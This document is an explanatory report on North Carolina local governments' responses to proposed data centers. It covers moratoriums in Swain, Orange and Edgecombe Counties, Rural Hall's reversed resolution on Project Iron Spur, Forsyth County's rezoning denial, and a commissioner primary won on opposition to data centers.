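The county does not control land use on the Qualla Boundary. The Eastern Band's Tribal Council adopted its own moratorium, with no end date, on May 7, according to WHQR's *EBCI passes indefinite moratorium on data centers* (2026). Mary Crowe, a resident who organizes for the Indigenous Environmental Network, cited Swain's vote as an example of what nearby communities were doing. Council member Shennelle Feather worried about water quality and the tribe's fishing industry. Some residents feared that a ban would limit the tribe's ability to store its own data, but the council said the ordinance did not cover such storage.

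#### The committee's work and the extension

By October 6, a Moratorium Committee was reviewing other counties' ordinances, drafting possible rules, and reporting to the commissioners on noise, light, vibration, wildlife and tourism. This account comes from Starbridge's *Board meetings, strategic plans, and buyer signals from Beth Floyd’s organization* (2026), a summary by a company that tracks local governments for vendors. At the October 6 meeting, residents raised concerns about a proposal to acquire the airport property, so Dills's idea was still under discussion.

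On November 17, the commissioners unanimously extended the moratorium by eight months, to December 21, 2027 (Levin, 2026, *Swain commissioners discuss regulation and transparency*). They also let the committee meet monthly instead of every two weeks. It will therefore meet about 13 times before the new deadline, compared with about 11 times before the original April deadline at the old pace.

This could matter if anyone challenged the extension. State law requires new facts to justify the extra time, and Levin's account of the meeting doesn't include any. A lawsuit seems unlikely while no developer has a project in the county, but a developer that arrived in summer 2027 would have a reason to sue.

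The commissioners also asked about the limits of the pause. Lawson asked whether rules for high-impact facilities might restrict schools, which are also classed that way. Baker, who had joined the committee, said the draft would list exclusions. Commissioner David Loftis asked why Duke Energy could still build transmission lines, since residents had objected to a proposed line along Needmore Road. Baker replied that the state regulates Duke, so the county could not stop it from building a substation it needed. She added that different laws govern the facilities that use the electricity, so Duke could not simply put a data center in the county.

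### Why zoning changes what a pause protects

Orange County's commissioners can refuse to rezone residential or agricultural land for a data center, with or without a moratorium. The moratorium mainly protects the county against applications in districts where a data center might be approved as some other permitted use, because the commissioners would not vote on those applications. There may be few such sites.

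Swain's commissioners could not block a data center by refusing to rezone land. Outside Bryson City, a landowner needs building permits, approval for a septic system or well if the site requires one, and any permits state agencies require. None of these lets the county decide whether a data center can be built next to a house.

Much of Swain County's ordinance closely matches Gates County's, including the exception for interior renovations, but the two differ in which approvals they suspend. Gates, which has zoning, suspended rezonings, special use permits and building permits. Swain suspended building permits and environmental health permits because those were the approvals it had.

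Swain's moratorium therefore matters more while it lasts, but the county is also more exposed when it ends. If both moratoriums expired without new rules, Swain would again have almost no say, while a developer in Orange would still face the existing UDO.

Smoky Mountain News pointed out that Swain has an advantage because it has no zoning. The 2024 law against down-zoning makes it hard for a county to remove uses that its zoning already allows, and Swain has no such uses to remove. Neighboring Jackson County already permits cryptocurrency mines under certain conditions, so stricter rules there might count as down-zoning.

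That advantage is probably real if Swain adopts a separate ordinance that sets distances, noise limits and buffers for data centers wherever they are built. It is less certain if the county adopts full zoning, because a first zoning map would take away uses that owners have now, and some owners might argue that the down-zoning law protects them too.

### Whether to act before there is a project

The main advantage of an early moratorium is that it exempts few projects. Rowan County's commissioners believed they had to exempt the site that had drawn the protests, and a judge in Chatham County ruled for the developer. Orange and Swain had no known project with a similar claim.

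Timing matters even more in a county without rules. Under permit choice, a developer who applies before the rules change can usually choose to follow the old ones. Swain had almost no rules on where a data center could go, so a developer who filed a complete application in February might have avoided most of the rules the county wrote later.

Jackson County adopted a one-year moratorium in August. Its planning director, Michael Poston, said at the time that a county that changes its rules after a data center is in place has to worry about "creating nonconformities" and whether the change is a down-zoning (Perri 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*).

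The objection is that a moratorium restricts what people can do with their land before anyone has shown that a data center would cause harm. An owner in Swain who hoped to sell to a developer must wait until the end of 2027, and the developer may have bought somewhere else by then. The county could also lose tax revenue, which is scarce because the federal government owns so much of the land and pays no property tax on it. The Marble data center paid about $362,000 in property taxes in 2023, which in Swain would be about $26 per resident.

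These costs matter, but they are hypothetical, as are the harms that residents fear from a data center nobody has proposed. The choice depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. Commissioners can repeal a moratorium at a later meeting, but if they allow a large data center and regret it, the building and its owner's legal protections remain. Maxey's warning that the county could not go back applies better to approving a data center than to pausing one. A later board could repeal even a permanent ban, although developers might have stopped looking at the county by then.

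This reasoning supports a short pause more than a long one. Taking twelve months to write rules from nothing is easy to defend, but taking twenty is harder to justify, especially with a committee that meets half as often. Orange's one-year pause restricts owners less because it exempts small data centers, but the county also needed it less.

Neighboring Macon County avoided a moratorium. On August 11, after hearing from more than a dozen residents, its commissioners unanimously amended an existing ordinance to deter data centers, according to *Macon County moves to restrict data centers* (Perrotti, 2026). Property owners there can already read the rules. The commission's chair, Josh Young, said opposition to data centers was one of the rare issues that united people across political differences. Swain could not have done the same as quickly because it had almost nothing to amend. Orange had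 a UDO and could have added a definition and a few basic standards first, then spent the year improving them.

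## Rural Hall: a town's resolution and its reversal

Rowan, Orange and Swain Counties could pause data centers because they control permits for land outside their towns. Rural Hall, a town of just over 3,000 people north of Winston-Salem, had no such power over the data center campus that a developer proposed across the street from its town hall. The site, about 129 acres of farmland, lay outside the town limits, so the Forsyth County commissioners would decide whether to rezone it.

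Residents asked Mayor Terry Bennett why the town had not adopted a moratorium, as other North Carolina towns had. Laissle reports in *Residents applaud Rural Hall council's stance against proposed data center* that Bennett said the town had no legal authority to adopt or enforce one, because it had no zoning ordinance of its own and no planning department. Rural Hall therefore probably had little to suspend, even inside its limits. The council could still pass a resolution stating its position.

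### Project Iron Spur

The Drox Group, a Charlotte developer, submitted a preliminary plan for Project Iron Spur in March 2026. Baxtel's *Drox* describes four two-story buildings totaling 1.3 million square feet, a Duke Energy substation and rows of diesel backup generators. The buildings would stand 78 feet tall, about the height of a six- or seven-story apartment block. Drox put the investment at $3 billion and planned to open the campus in 2028 and expand it through 2033. Buildings of that size would have a capacity of very roughly 180 to 220 MW at the power densities of Edged's data center in Arizona and Flexential's proposal in Salisbury.

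Early reaction was mostly hostile. Don Martin, who chairs the county commissioners, said only one of the 10 or 12 emails he had received by mid-March was in favor, according to WFAE's *Residents are pushing back on proposed Rural Hall data center, commissioners say* (2026). Commissioner Dan Besse had heard much the same. He said county leaders had raised the idea of recruiting data centers months earlier, and the board's reaction had been mixed. Part of his own concern was that Forsyth, a small county with a large and growing population, needed its remaining open land for housing and for industries that employ more people.

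Residents were more worried about living next to the campus. In an online petition, *Oppose the Proposed Data Center Rezoning in Rural Hall, NC*, they objected to round-the-clock noise and light, construction traffic, heavy use of water and electricity, and the loss of farmland and property values. They also asked for a transparent review with real chances to take part. By mid-May the petition had 4,010 signatures, more than the town's population, so many of the signers must have lived elsewhere.

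### The April resolution

The first version of the council's resolution set conditions for approving the project. In April, the council unanimously passed a revised version that opposed the rezoning outright.

A conditional resolution would have given Drox a list of demands and the commissioners a reason to approve the project if Drox met them. The outright version was easier for the commissioners to understand and closer to what the petition asked for, but it gave Drox nothing to negotiate over. Neither version could bind the county, so the town was mainly deciding whether it wanted to stop the project or shape it.

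Residents applauded the decision at a town hall meeting. One resident, Carole Newsome, told the council that opposing the project was one step to "encourage Forsyth County to listen to our voices," Laissle reported. She evidently expected the county commissioners to care about the town's view, though they weren't required to.

### The planning board recommends denial

The rezoning went first to the joint planning board of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County. The board was due to consider it on April 9 and then on May 14, but voted on June 11, in a room so full that the county needed overflow space. Michael Foess, who represented Drox, said the campus would keep noise below 60 decibels and use little water. He said Drox had met with nearby residents and had since lowered one building and added a public recreation area. He also compared AI's position to that of Netflix and Blockbuster in 2007,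 and said Forsyth had a chance to be "on the right side of that moment."

That comparison is of little use to a county deciding whether a particular field is a good place for a data center. Foess's fiscal argument was more relevant. He said the county would gain nearly $80 million in tax revenue over 10 years, according to WFAE's *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center*.

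Board member Lindsey Schwab accepted that the county desperately needed the money but questioned what the community would lose in exchange. She said the project conflicted with the county's land-use plan, which recommends limiting industry's effects on surrounding areas. The board voted 7–2 to recommend denial, according to Govly's *City/County Planning Board Meeting June 11, 2026* (2026). Its reasons included building size, noise, and the spread of industry into a rural residential area.

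Eight days later a Forsyth resident started a petition in favor of the project, *Tell the Forsyth County Commissioners*. It drew 45 signatures, but it made some of the better arguments for approval. The site was farmland zoned residential, so denying the rezoning would not necessarily keep it open. The petition predicted a subdivision of about 345 houses, whose residents would need schools, roads and emergency services. It said Drox had agreed to enforceable conditions on noise, lighting and buffers, cut the number of buildings, and moved the substation away from homes. The owners, a local family, could no longer sustain the farm and wanted to sell.

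The prediction of 345 houses is plausible, since that is fewer than three per acre. Studies of local budgets often find that new houses cost more in services than they generate in taxes. But people need somewhere to live, and Besse had named housing as one of the uses that data centers would displace.

The petition was less fair to the planning staff. It said they had recommended denial only on a technical point, that the project did not match an older land-use plan. But planning director Chris Murphy gave a more substantial reason at a July briefing. He said the scale and intensity of the campus could cause "significant offsite impacts to nearby residents," according to WHQR's *Proposed Rural Hall data center up for public hearing Thursday* (2026).

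### What annexation was worth

On June 22, eleven days after the planning board's vote, Rural Hall's council reversed its position. Laissle reports in *Rural Hall drops opposition to proposed data center* that Bennett said a key factor was the developer's written promise that the town could annex and tax the site if the project went ahead.

A town can be affected by noise and construction traffic from a data center outside its limits, but it cannot tax the property. Rural Hall would collect no property tax on the campus unless it annexed the land, while the county would collect it either way. Other small towns face the same problem. *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the mayor of Ross, Texas, is dealing with a developer's 520-acre site next to the town, which has no authority over it.

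Foess's figure of $80 million over 10 years gives a rough idea of what was at stake:

- **County revenue:** $80 million ÷ 10 = $8 million a year, or about $20 for each of Forsyth's roughly 400,000 residents.
- **Implied taxable value:** at an illustrative county rate of 60 cents per $100, $8 million a year requires an average of about $1.3 billion in taxable property.
- **Town revenue after annexation:** at an assumed town rate of 30 cents per $100, the same property would yield about $4 million a year, or more than $1,000 per resident.

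The taxable value is less than half of the promised $3 billion, which seems reasonable for a campus that Drox would build in stages and fill with equipment that loses value quickly. The actual tax rates would change the totals, but the town's gain per resident would still be many times the county's. Some of the money would go to fire protection and other services for the campus.

Cardinal & Pine's *Rural Hall residents outraged over town council reversing decision to oppose data center* reported that council members argued, without providing evidence, that the project would lower taxes. The project could have lowered taxes if Drox had built the campus, the town had annexed it, and a later council had cut the rate instead of spending the new revenue. The council could have made a much stronger case by publishing an estimate with its assumptions.

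### How binding the promise was

The promise was probably worth much less than $4 million a year, because the town had no sure way to collect the money. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160A‑31. Annexation by petition*, a town board may annex adjoining land after all its owners sign a petition. According to the Town of Chapel Hill, land still counts as adjoining if only a street separates it from the town line.

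The farm family apparently still owned the land in June, and a developer's letter is not a petition from the owners, so the promise depended on Drox either buying the land or persuading the family to sign a petition. Drox might also have sold the site after the rezoning, as developers often do, to a company that had made the town no promise. The town might have been able to enforce a contract that bound later owners, but Laissle's report mentions only a written promise.

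The order of events also favored the developer. Drox would get the town's support before the commissioners voted, while the town would have to wait until afterward for annexation. By then the owner would already have the zoning, and signing the annexation petition would add millions of dollars a year to its tax bill. Drox may well have meant to keep its word, and breaking it would have hurt the company's reputation in other towns. Still, the council could have asked for a signed petition to hold until the county decided.

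Annexation would also have come too late to give the town much control. The county would already have approved the design, and Rural Hall had no zoning ordinance to apply to later changes.

### The argument in the council chamber

Residents shouted criticism from the gallery on June 22, and Bennett answered, "No, I'm not selling out." He explained the vote by saying, "If the county decides to do it, and we do nothing, we get nothing."

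If the town's position had no effect on the commissioners, Bennett was right that accepting the offer made sense. If the county approved the campus, the town might receive the tax revenue, and if the county refused, the town would have lost nothing by asking. "Nothing" was a slight exaggeration, since Rural Hall's residents also pay county taxes and use county services, but their share of the county's gain would have been small.

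Residents such as Newsome had supported the April resolution because they thought it would influence the commissioners. If they were right, withdrawing it made the campus more likely. The people living closest would bear the noise and traffic, while the whole town might share the revenue. A lower tax bill was poor compensation for someone who thought the project would spoil the place where they lived. The council also reversed itself within about two months of a unanimous vote, which gave residents some reason to feel misled.

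Bennett's other reason was that the plan had improved since April. Drox had increased the setbacks and reduced the number of buildings in response to complaints, and the council would have been stubborn to ignore these real concessions. But at least some of the changes Drox advertised, including the lower building and the recreation area, were already in the plan that the planning board had just voted against.

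The new resolution withdrew the town's opposition and acknowledged the annexation commitment. Laissle described it as supporting the project and noted that it carried no legal weight in the county's decision. The council could perhaps have taken a neutral position and still pursued annexation, since the reporting does not show that Drox required an endorsement in return for its promise.

### The commissioners' vote

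The commissioners held their hearing on July 30 and denied the rezoning 5–2, with only Martin and Gloria Whisenhunt in favor. By then the board had received more than 400 emails and heard dozens of speakers. WFAE's *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal* (2026) reported that the overwhelming opposition drove many of the commissioners' decisions. Commissioner Gray Wilson did not think the board should decide that residents ought to have a data center and "just cram it down everybody's throat."

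The council's reversal did not win over a majority of the commissioners. It may have gained one vote or none, but the emails and speakers seem to have mattered more than the town's official position. That supports Bennett's view that the council had little influence, though it also means the residents who kept writing to the county had judged the commissioners well.

Rural Hall got no new tax base because the annexation offer depended on county approval. The site kept its residential zoning, so the family could still sell it for houses.

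### Why Forsyth County did not adopt a moratorium

The commissioners said they were not against data centers in general but needed to work out where they belonged. The county's zoning already determined much of this. *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question* (Montgomery, 2026) reported in mid-September that staff had told the commissioners data centers were allowed by right in many nonresidential districts. A developer who bought land in one of those districts would not need a vote like the one that stopped Project Iron Spur. The state's down-zoning law also limited how far the county could tighten the rules without the landowners' consent.

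Besse drafted a 180-day pause on large data centers, during which the county would review possible safeguards. *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse's draft details proposed safeguards* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the other commissioners declined at the end of September to send the draft to a public hearing. Their decision ended the proposal before residents could formally comment. Besse said it lacked support.

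Laissle reported that the county attorney had raised concerns about possible legal challenges. The ruling against Chatham County, which had also paused a by-right use, had come only weeks earlier. A six-month pause that exempted projects already under way would probably have been safer than Chatham's, because no developer in Forsyth is known to have had a claim like Eco TIP West's. A developer could still have made the down-zoning argument.

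A moratorium might also have achieved less in Forsyth than in a county with no rules, because the down-zoning law would still have applied after the moratorium ended. The commissioners could have used the six months to write noise limits or setbacks. They could also write those without a moratorium, but a developer might apply first.

A by-right project could be worse for Forsyth's small towns than Project Iron Spur, because a developer that needs no vote from the county has much less reason to offer a neighboring town anything. Drox offered Rural Hall annexation while it was seeking a rezoning.

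## Edgecombe County: the fight over selling public land

Edgecombe County owned its disputed site, so its commissioners had far more control than Rural Hall's council, which could only state an opinion about the farm across from its town hall. Energy Storage Solutions wanted to buy the site, about 120 acres in the Kingsboro industrial park between Rocky Mount and Tarboro, for a data center. The commissioners changed the zoning in November 2025 to allow one, but that did not oblige them to sell. If they did sell, they could set terms that a zoning ordinance can't impose.

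### How a county sells land to a developer

North Carolina counties normally have to sell land through competitive bidding and can't attach conditions, according to the UNC School of Government's *Statutory Authority for Conveying Real Property to Private Entity*. The buyer has to follow only the laws that apply to any owner.

Economic development is an exception. The North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 158-7.1* lets a county negotiate privately with one company and attach any conditions it considers in the public interest. The commissioners must publish a notice at least 10 days before a public hearing, hold the hearing and approve the sale. An older text of the same subsection, in Justia's *2009 North Carolina Code*, requires the notice to give the land's value and the proposed price, and requires the commissioners to determine the probable average wage before they sell.

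A county can also accept less cash than the land is worth. Mulligan explains in *Conveyance of Local Government Property to Nonprofit EDC for Industrial Park* that the county may count the tax revenue it expects from the sale over the next 10 years toward the price. Energy Storage Solutions predicted about $525 million in taxes over the first seven years. Even at the $440,000 an acre that EDC Charlotte paid in Rowan County, 120 acres would cost about $53 million, so the predicted taxes would have covered the price about ten times over.

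Tax revenue alone does not justify a discount, though. The sale must bring other public benefits, such as a substantial number of jobs that pay at least the county's average wage. The buyer must also sign a contract to build within five years, and the land returns to the county if the buyer doesn't build in time. If the county spends money on the deal, the agreement must let the county recover that money when the company creates fewer jobs or invests less than promised. The legality of a discounted sale could therefore have depended on the number of permanent jobs at Kingsboro. The county does not appear to have announced a price, so it is unclear whether it was considering a discount.

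### The earlier proposal in Tarboro

Energy Storage Solutions, a Rocky Mount company, first tried to build a data center in Tarboro, the county seat. In 2025 it applied to the town for a special use permit on 52 acres off Anaconda Road. Company president Dan Shaffer expected the project to cost $6.4 billion over three to five years and use 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Fox Business' *North Carolina residents fight back against massive tech project*. The company projected 500 jobs.

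Baxtel's *Energy Storage Solutions* describes eight units, four of 25 MW and four of 50 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Natural gas generators on the site, supported by a large battery, would have supplied the electricity.

The company may never have built a data center. Its founders came from a solar firm that worked in North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia, according to Baxtel. Public Radio East's *Opposition mounts to proposed large data center in Edgecombe County* credited the company with smaller data center campuses in the same three states, but that may be a mix-up with the solar projects. Baxtel lists more than 7,500 MW of data centers planned by the company, over a third of the generating capacity that Duke Energy Carolinas owns.

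Tarboro's council first postponed its decision so it could gather more information, then rejected the special use permit 6–1 in September 2025. Baxtel reported that council members said they had not done enough research to make an informed decision. That is a risky reason for a refusal, because the decision on a special use permit depends on the evidence at the hearing. It is safer for members who need more information to ask for it and wait.

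The company sued, arguing that its project met all technical and zoning requirements. The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. By the start of August 2026, the company's president expected to drop the lawsuit after a settlement with the town and said it would not build a data center there, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). The settlement terms do not appear to be public.

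The company would have had a much weaker case if the county had turned it down at Kingsboro, because a company has no right to buy public land, whereas a permit applicant who meets the standards has a right to the permit.

### The November 2025 text amendment

On November 3, 2025, less than two months after Tarboro's vote, the county commissioners added data centers to the uses allowed by right in the general industrial district, which covers Kingsboro. Cryptocurrency mines still needed a conditional rezoning or a planned development. Citizen Portal's *Edgecombe County OKs UDO change to allow data centers* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, gives the main standards:

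- **Setbacks:** 100 feet from the property line, or 500 feet where the land borders a residential lot with an existing or approved home.
- **Noise:** no more than 60 dBA at the property line. The developer pays for an independent check, and the county chooses who does it.
- **Utilities:** written confirmation from public suppliers that they have enough electricity and water.
- **Generators:** full enclosure, fire protection, and all required state and federal permits.

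Staff had proposed noise limits of 60 dBA by day and 50 at night. The commissioners also discussed limits of 70 and 55, and a rule against any increase over background noise. They settled on requiring engineers to design each project to stay within 60 dBA. It is unclear whether they kept the stricter nighttime limit. Staff had measured noise levels from the low 50s to the mid-60s around Kingsboro, but only in the daytime, when neighbors are least likely to notice a steady hum.

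At the hearing, developers and an insurance broker offered bonds, which would pay the county if a company abandoned construction or left without clearing the site. County staff said the zoning ordinance could not require bonds from every data center in the industrial district, but the county could demand them as a condition of selling its own land. The county was worried about an inexperienced developer, so being able to demand bonds was probably the greatest benefit of owning the site.

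The amendment would also be hard to reverse. Removing data centers from the permitted uses would now be a down-zoning, which would need the consent of every affected owner in the industrial district. The county could consent only for its own parcels.

### Why the project had two sizes

Some reports described the Kingsboro project as a 900 MW campus costing $19.2 billion. Other sources, including the residents' petition, put it at 300 MW and about $6 billion. The company's other proposals may explain the difference.

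| Proposal | Capacity | Investment | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarboro | 300 MW | $6.4 billion | 52 acres |
| Fayetteville | 300 MW | $6.4 billion | About 50 acres |
| Kingsboro, smaller version | 300 MW | About $6 billion | Not specified |
| Kingsboro, larger version | 900 MW | $19.2 billion | 155 to 300 acres |

The Fayetteville figures come from Hoodline's *Fayetteville Slams Brakes on $6.4 Billion Data Center Gambit* (2026). Data Center Map's *Kingsboro NetZero Campus* lists the same eight units for Kingsboro as the company had planned for Tarboro. The company apparently had one standard 300 MW design, and the larger Kingsboro figures are exactly three times the figures for one build of it. Shaffer used the $19.2 billion figure for "the campus as a whole," so the smaller figure probably described a first stage.

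This also explains why the acreage varied. Two copies at 50 acres each would fit on the county's 120 acres, but three would need more land. The company never submitted a formal proposal, so nobody outside it could confirm how much it intended to build or when.

Comparing the tax revenue from the full campus with the water use of a single copy would make the project look about three times better than it was.

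### The December 1 meeting

Residents formed Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability in November, soon after the zoning vote. The group met at a church on November 25, with 50 or 60 people in the room and more than 600 watching online. Assistant County Manager Mike Matthews attended and compared the Kingsboro project to Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis, which the commissioners had visited earlier that year. Sound Rivers' *Kingsboro data center concerns spark big turnout* (2025) reported that Matthews appeared to support the project.

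The commissioners had good reason to visit Memphis, where xAI also generated power on site with natural gas. Opponents knew the same facility for its pollution. xAI had run 35 gas turbines there without permits, according to WHQR's *Proposed Edgecombe County data center draws criticism during county meeting*. Edgecombe's new ordinance required permits, which would have made unpermitted turbines less likely, but permits limit emissions without eliminating them.

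The commissioners had planned to vote on the land sale on December 1 but took the vote off the agenda because Energy Storage Solutions had not sent them a proposal. They could hardly have gone ahead without one, since state law requires a county to consider the price of the land and the wages of the people who will work there.

Opponents came anyway, many wearing red. Janice Bulluck, an organizer, presented a petition with 257 signatures, almost 180 of them from local residents. James Wrenn compared data centers to "the hog farms and slaughterhouses of the 1990s." In 1996, he had helped stop a proposed slaughterhouse at Kingsboro that would have killed up to 30,000 hogs a day. David Batts, who would soon run for a seat on the board, also spoke.

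On January 2, more than 50 people met in Tarboro with the county manager, Eric Evans, and Commissioner Donald Boswell. Sound Rivers' *‘No answers’ at second Kingsboro data center meeting* (2026) reported that officials still said they would take no action until they had a final proposal.

### The case for the sale

Edgecombe is one of the poorest counties in North Carolina, and in fall 2025 it tied with neighboring Halifax for the state's highest unemployment rate. The county had spent years trying to fill the industrial park. Triangle Tyre, a Chinese company, announced a factory there in 2017 and later canceled it. The shopping company QVC employed about 2,000 people at its Kingsboro distribution center until a fire destroyed the building in 2021. Natron, a California battery maker, promised a $1.4 billion plant with 1,000 jobs, then closed in September 2025.

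Evans argued that Energy Storage Solutions was different from most data center developers. In Carolina Public Press' *Finding hope in Edgecombe after latest job creator doesn't pan out*, he said the county had turned down another project that was just "a big building with a lot of servers on racks" and would have used up the county's electrical capacity. The article identifies that project as the one in Tarboro and wrongly says the county board rejected it. The Tarboro plan also included its own gas generators, which doesn't fit Evans's description, so he may have meant a third project.

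Shaffer planned to supply the campus with its own 1,800 MW of mostly gas generation, twice what the campus needed, so that it could keep running during repairs. Supporters said the company could sell surplus power to the regional grid. Generating its own power would have given households less reason to fear paying for new power plants to serve the campus, a common objection to data centers, but residents still raised their bills as a concern.

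The strongest argument was tax revenue. Shaffer predicted an average of $75 million a year over the first seven years, or more than $1,500 a year for each of the county's roughly 48,000 residents. The county's total budget was $82 million. At an illustrative tax rate of 60 cents per $100, raising that much would require an average of $12.5 billion in taxable property, about 65% of the planned investment. At 90 cents, it would require $8.3 billion. The prediction was possible for a finished campus full of fairly new equipment, but optimistic for one that the company would build in stages while the first servers lost value.

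### The case against it

Opponents' best argument was that the county knew too little about the company to sell it land. Natron had at least paid the county $700,000 over seven months for exclusive rights to its site, but the county turned other companies away during that time. The county risked losing other buyers again if it held land for another company without proven funding. A contract could have returned the land to the county after five years if the company built nothing, but the county could not have sold it to anyone else in the meantime.

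The promised jobs were also uncertain. Evans cited 1,000 and Shaffer "500 or 1,000." The employers would be the future tenants, whom the company hadn't named. Rania Masri, co-director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, told the commissioners that the company's own documents listed only 69 permanent positions, a third of them in security or cleaning. *Updates On the Fight Against Data Centers* (Masri, 2025) does not make clear whether that number was for one 300 MW copy or all three.

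Judging by other data centers, a few hundred jobs at Kingsboro seems more likely than either 69 or 1,000. Flexential estimated 40 jobs for 55 MW in Salisbury. That ratio would give about 650 jobs at 900 MW, but large campuses usually need fewer workers per megawatt. Google's campus in Lenoir has about 250 workers, including contractors.

Masri also said that depreciation might leave the company paying no local property tax by the seventh year. That is unlikely for a campus still in operation, because the land, buildings and generators would remain taxable. A steep fall in tax revenue was still a risk, especially if the tenants did not replace their servers.

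Shaffer told WHQR that he did not know how much water the site would need. Masri said the company had claimed 500,000 gallons a day, the same figure it had given for Tarboro. If that covered only one of the 300 MW copies, the full 900 MW campus would use 1.5 million gallons a day. Opponents warned of up to 5 million, which is plausible if the campus used mostly evaporative cooling. The City of Rocky Mount, which draws on the Tar River, would have supplied the water, and the county was in severe drought.

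WHQR also reported that gas turbines use about 2,800 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. That is far more than the roughly 200 gallons an efficient gas plant evaporates, probably because the higher figure includes water that a plant takes from a river and returns. Turbines without a steam cycle need even less than 200 gallons.

Air pollution was a bigger issue here than at sites that would rely on the grid. The company advertised a "carbon sponge" that would capture 130% of the campus's carbon dioxide emissions. A 300 MW data center at an 80% load factor uses about 2.1 million MWh a year, and generating that much in efficient gas plants would emit roughly 840,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. To reach 130%, the company would have to capture all of it and remove another 250,000 tons from the air. Carbon capture projects at power plants usually aim for 90% or 95%, so the commissioners had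 good reason to ask for proof. Even a working system might not remove the nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog.

Many opponents said they would welcome other industries, and Kingsboro's history partly supported their case. After the commissioners rejected the slaughterhouse in 1996, QVC moved in and eventually employed about as many people as the slaughterhouse had promised. But the failures of Triangle Tyre and Natron show that the county could not count on a better offer.

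### The advisory committee

The county manager's office surveyed residents about data centers and received almost 400 responses, 82% of them opposed, according to Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability's *Don't Sell Edgecombe County to Big Tech Polluter Interests!* (2025). People chose whether to respond, so the survey probably overstated the opposition, but it still gave the commissioners more information than public comments alone.

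The county then created an advisory committee, as it had when residents objected to solar farms on agricultural land. The committee, led by Evans, first met in March 2026. Its members included supporters and opponents of data centers, neutral residents, county staff and subject specialists. One specialist was Katey Zimmerman, who monitors the Tar and Pamlico rivers for the environmental group Sound Rivers. Zimmerman said some members had a financial interest in the project, according to Sound Rivers' *Riverkeeper attends first Edgecombe Co. data-center advisory group meeting* (2026). Several others belonged to the neighbors' group.

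Evans presented the committee's report to the commissioners in late June. The recommendation with the most support was a ban on hyperscale data centers in the county. Sound Rivers quoted Zimmerman as saying that neither the technology nor the state's rules could yet protect residents adequately. Evans advised the commissioners to study the research before making any decision about data centers.

A ban would have been difficult to adopt because the commissioners had made data centers a permitted use only seven months earlier. Refusing to sell the Kingsboro land required no zoning change.

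At the same meeting, Bulluck presented a petition against data centers with 1,600 signatures, up from 257 in December. The new total equals about 3% of the county's population, though some signers probably lived elsewhere. Energy Storage Solutions had still not submitted an application, a full proposal or proof of funding.

### Why the developer withdrew

Energy Storage Solutions withdrew its offer in early July 2026, about two weeks after the committee's report. Evans told the commissioners that the project was no longer under consideration, and they voted to return the company's deposit.

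In Sound Rivers' *Developer withdraws offer for data-center land purchase* (2026), Zimmerman said the work the neighbors' group did over the year was "absolutely what drove the decision." She had worked with the group and served on the committee, so she was not a neutral observer.

The company's own explanation partly supports her. Its president said investors had insisted on moving ahead with projects in "friendlier communities," TMC Insight reported. The commissioners had also voted in June to schedule a hearing on a two-year moratorium, and their chair said residents' views had strongly influenced the board's position. If the prospect of a moratorium deterred the investors, residents contributed to that decision too.

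But the president's explanation is hard to check, and a developer that can't raise enough money has a reason to blame the neighbors. The company had months to submit a proposal after the commissioners postponed the sale in December, and nothing in the reporting suggests that opponents stopped it. Its missing paperwork caused at least the first delay, and the lack of financial information could mean that its investors had never fully committed.

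The opposition probably contributed to the withdrawal. Without it, the commissioners might have been more patient, and a committee would not have spent months examining the project. But the withdrawal can't be attributed to residents alone, because the company never showed that it could pay for a $19.2 billion campus, or even the first third of one. If Energy Storage Solutions builds the same design somewhere else, its explanation will be more convincing. Fayetteville, one of the other places it had approached, had already slowed the company's proposal in April.

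### The vote on August 3

Although the project was gone, the commissioners still voted 5–0 on August 3 to pause data center construction for two years. A few people spoke at the public hearing before the vote. Two of the seven commissioners were absent, and the others did not discuss the moratorium before voting, Sound Rivers reported.

Zimmerman said the pause would give the county time to revise its unified development ordinance and prepare for future proposals. She also hoped the state would change the down-zoning law before the moratorium ended, which would make it easier to reverse the November 2025 amendment.

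Two years is twice as long as most of the county moratoriums. Edgecombe may have trouble showing that it needs the time, because it already had data center standards that were nine months old. Waiting for the legislature to change another law is probably not a good enough reason. The county could argue that its committee had found problems the standards did not cover, such as water use and air pollution.

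A lawsuit seemed less likely once Energy Storage Solutions left, but another owner of industrial land could still bring one. The moratorium matters most for privately owned sites in the industrial district, where a developer could otherwise apply to build by right. The county can still stop a data center on the 120 acres at Kingsboro by keeping the land.

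## From public comment to the ballot

Eight months before Edgecombe County's commissioners adopted their moratorium, David Batts told them, "We will primary you," meaning that residents would try to replace them in their own party's primary. He was speaking at the December 1, 2025 meeting about the Kingsboro land sale, and did not say that he would be the challenger. Public Radio East's *Opposition to data centers is 'catching a fire' across North Carolina* follows Batts, a 69-year-old Army veteran who lives about a mile from the site, through the race that came next.

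His timing was convenient because party candidates could enter the 2026 races from December 1 to December 19, judging by the filing dates in the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Candidate List Grouped by Contest* (2026). The primary was on March 3. These dates also matter in Stokes and Rowan Counties, because a dispute that began after filing closed could still influence primary voters but couldn't bring in a new candidate.

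### Batts and Boswell

Batts ran against Donald Boswell, a four-term incumbent, in the Democratic primary for the county's sixth district, which includes Kingsboro. Batts's campaign signs read "Vote no for data centers." Boswell told the Rocky Mount Telegram that he would not take a position on the Kingsboro project because he hadn't seen the developer's finances. He was more favorable toward data centers in general. "I can't find anything wrong with them," he said, adding that he had done all the research he could.

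Batts won the Democratic primary for Edgecombe County Commissioner, District 6, by 337 votes to 162 (67.5% to 32.5%), according to the voter information site Branch Politics.

That is better than two to one, but only 499 people voted, and Boswell would have won if 88 of Batts's voters had switched. A November meeting of the neighbors' group had drawn more than 600 online viewers. Many of them must have lived outside the district, but a group that size can decide such a small primary if its members vote. Only about 19.7% of registered voters turned out statewide, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2026).

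This race is the best evidence in the state that an incumbent lost a seat because of data centers. The two candidates had different views on the issue, the site was in the district, and Batts, the challenger, campaigned mainly on data centers and credited them for his win. But there was no exit poll, and Boswell may have lost support for other reasons over four terms.

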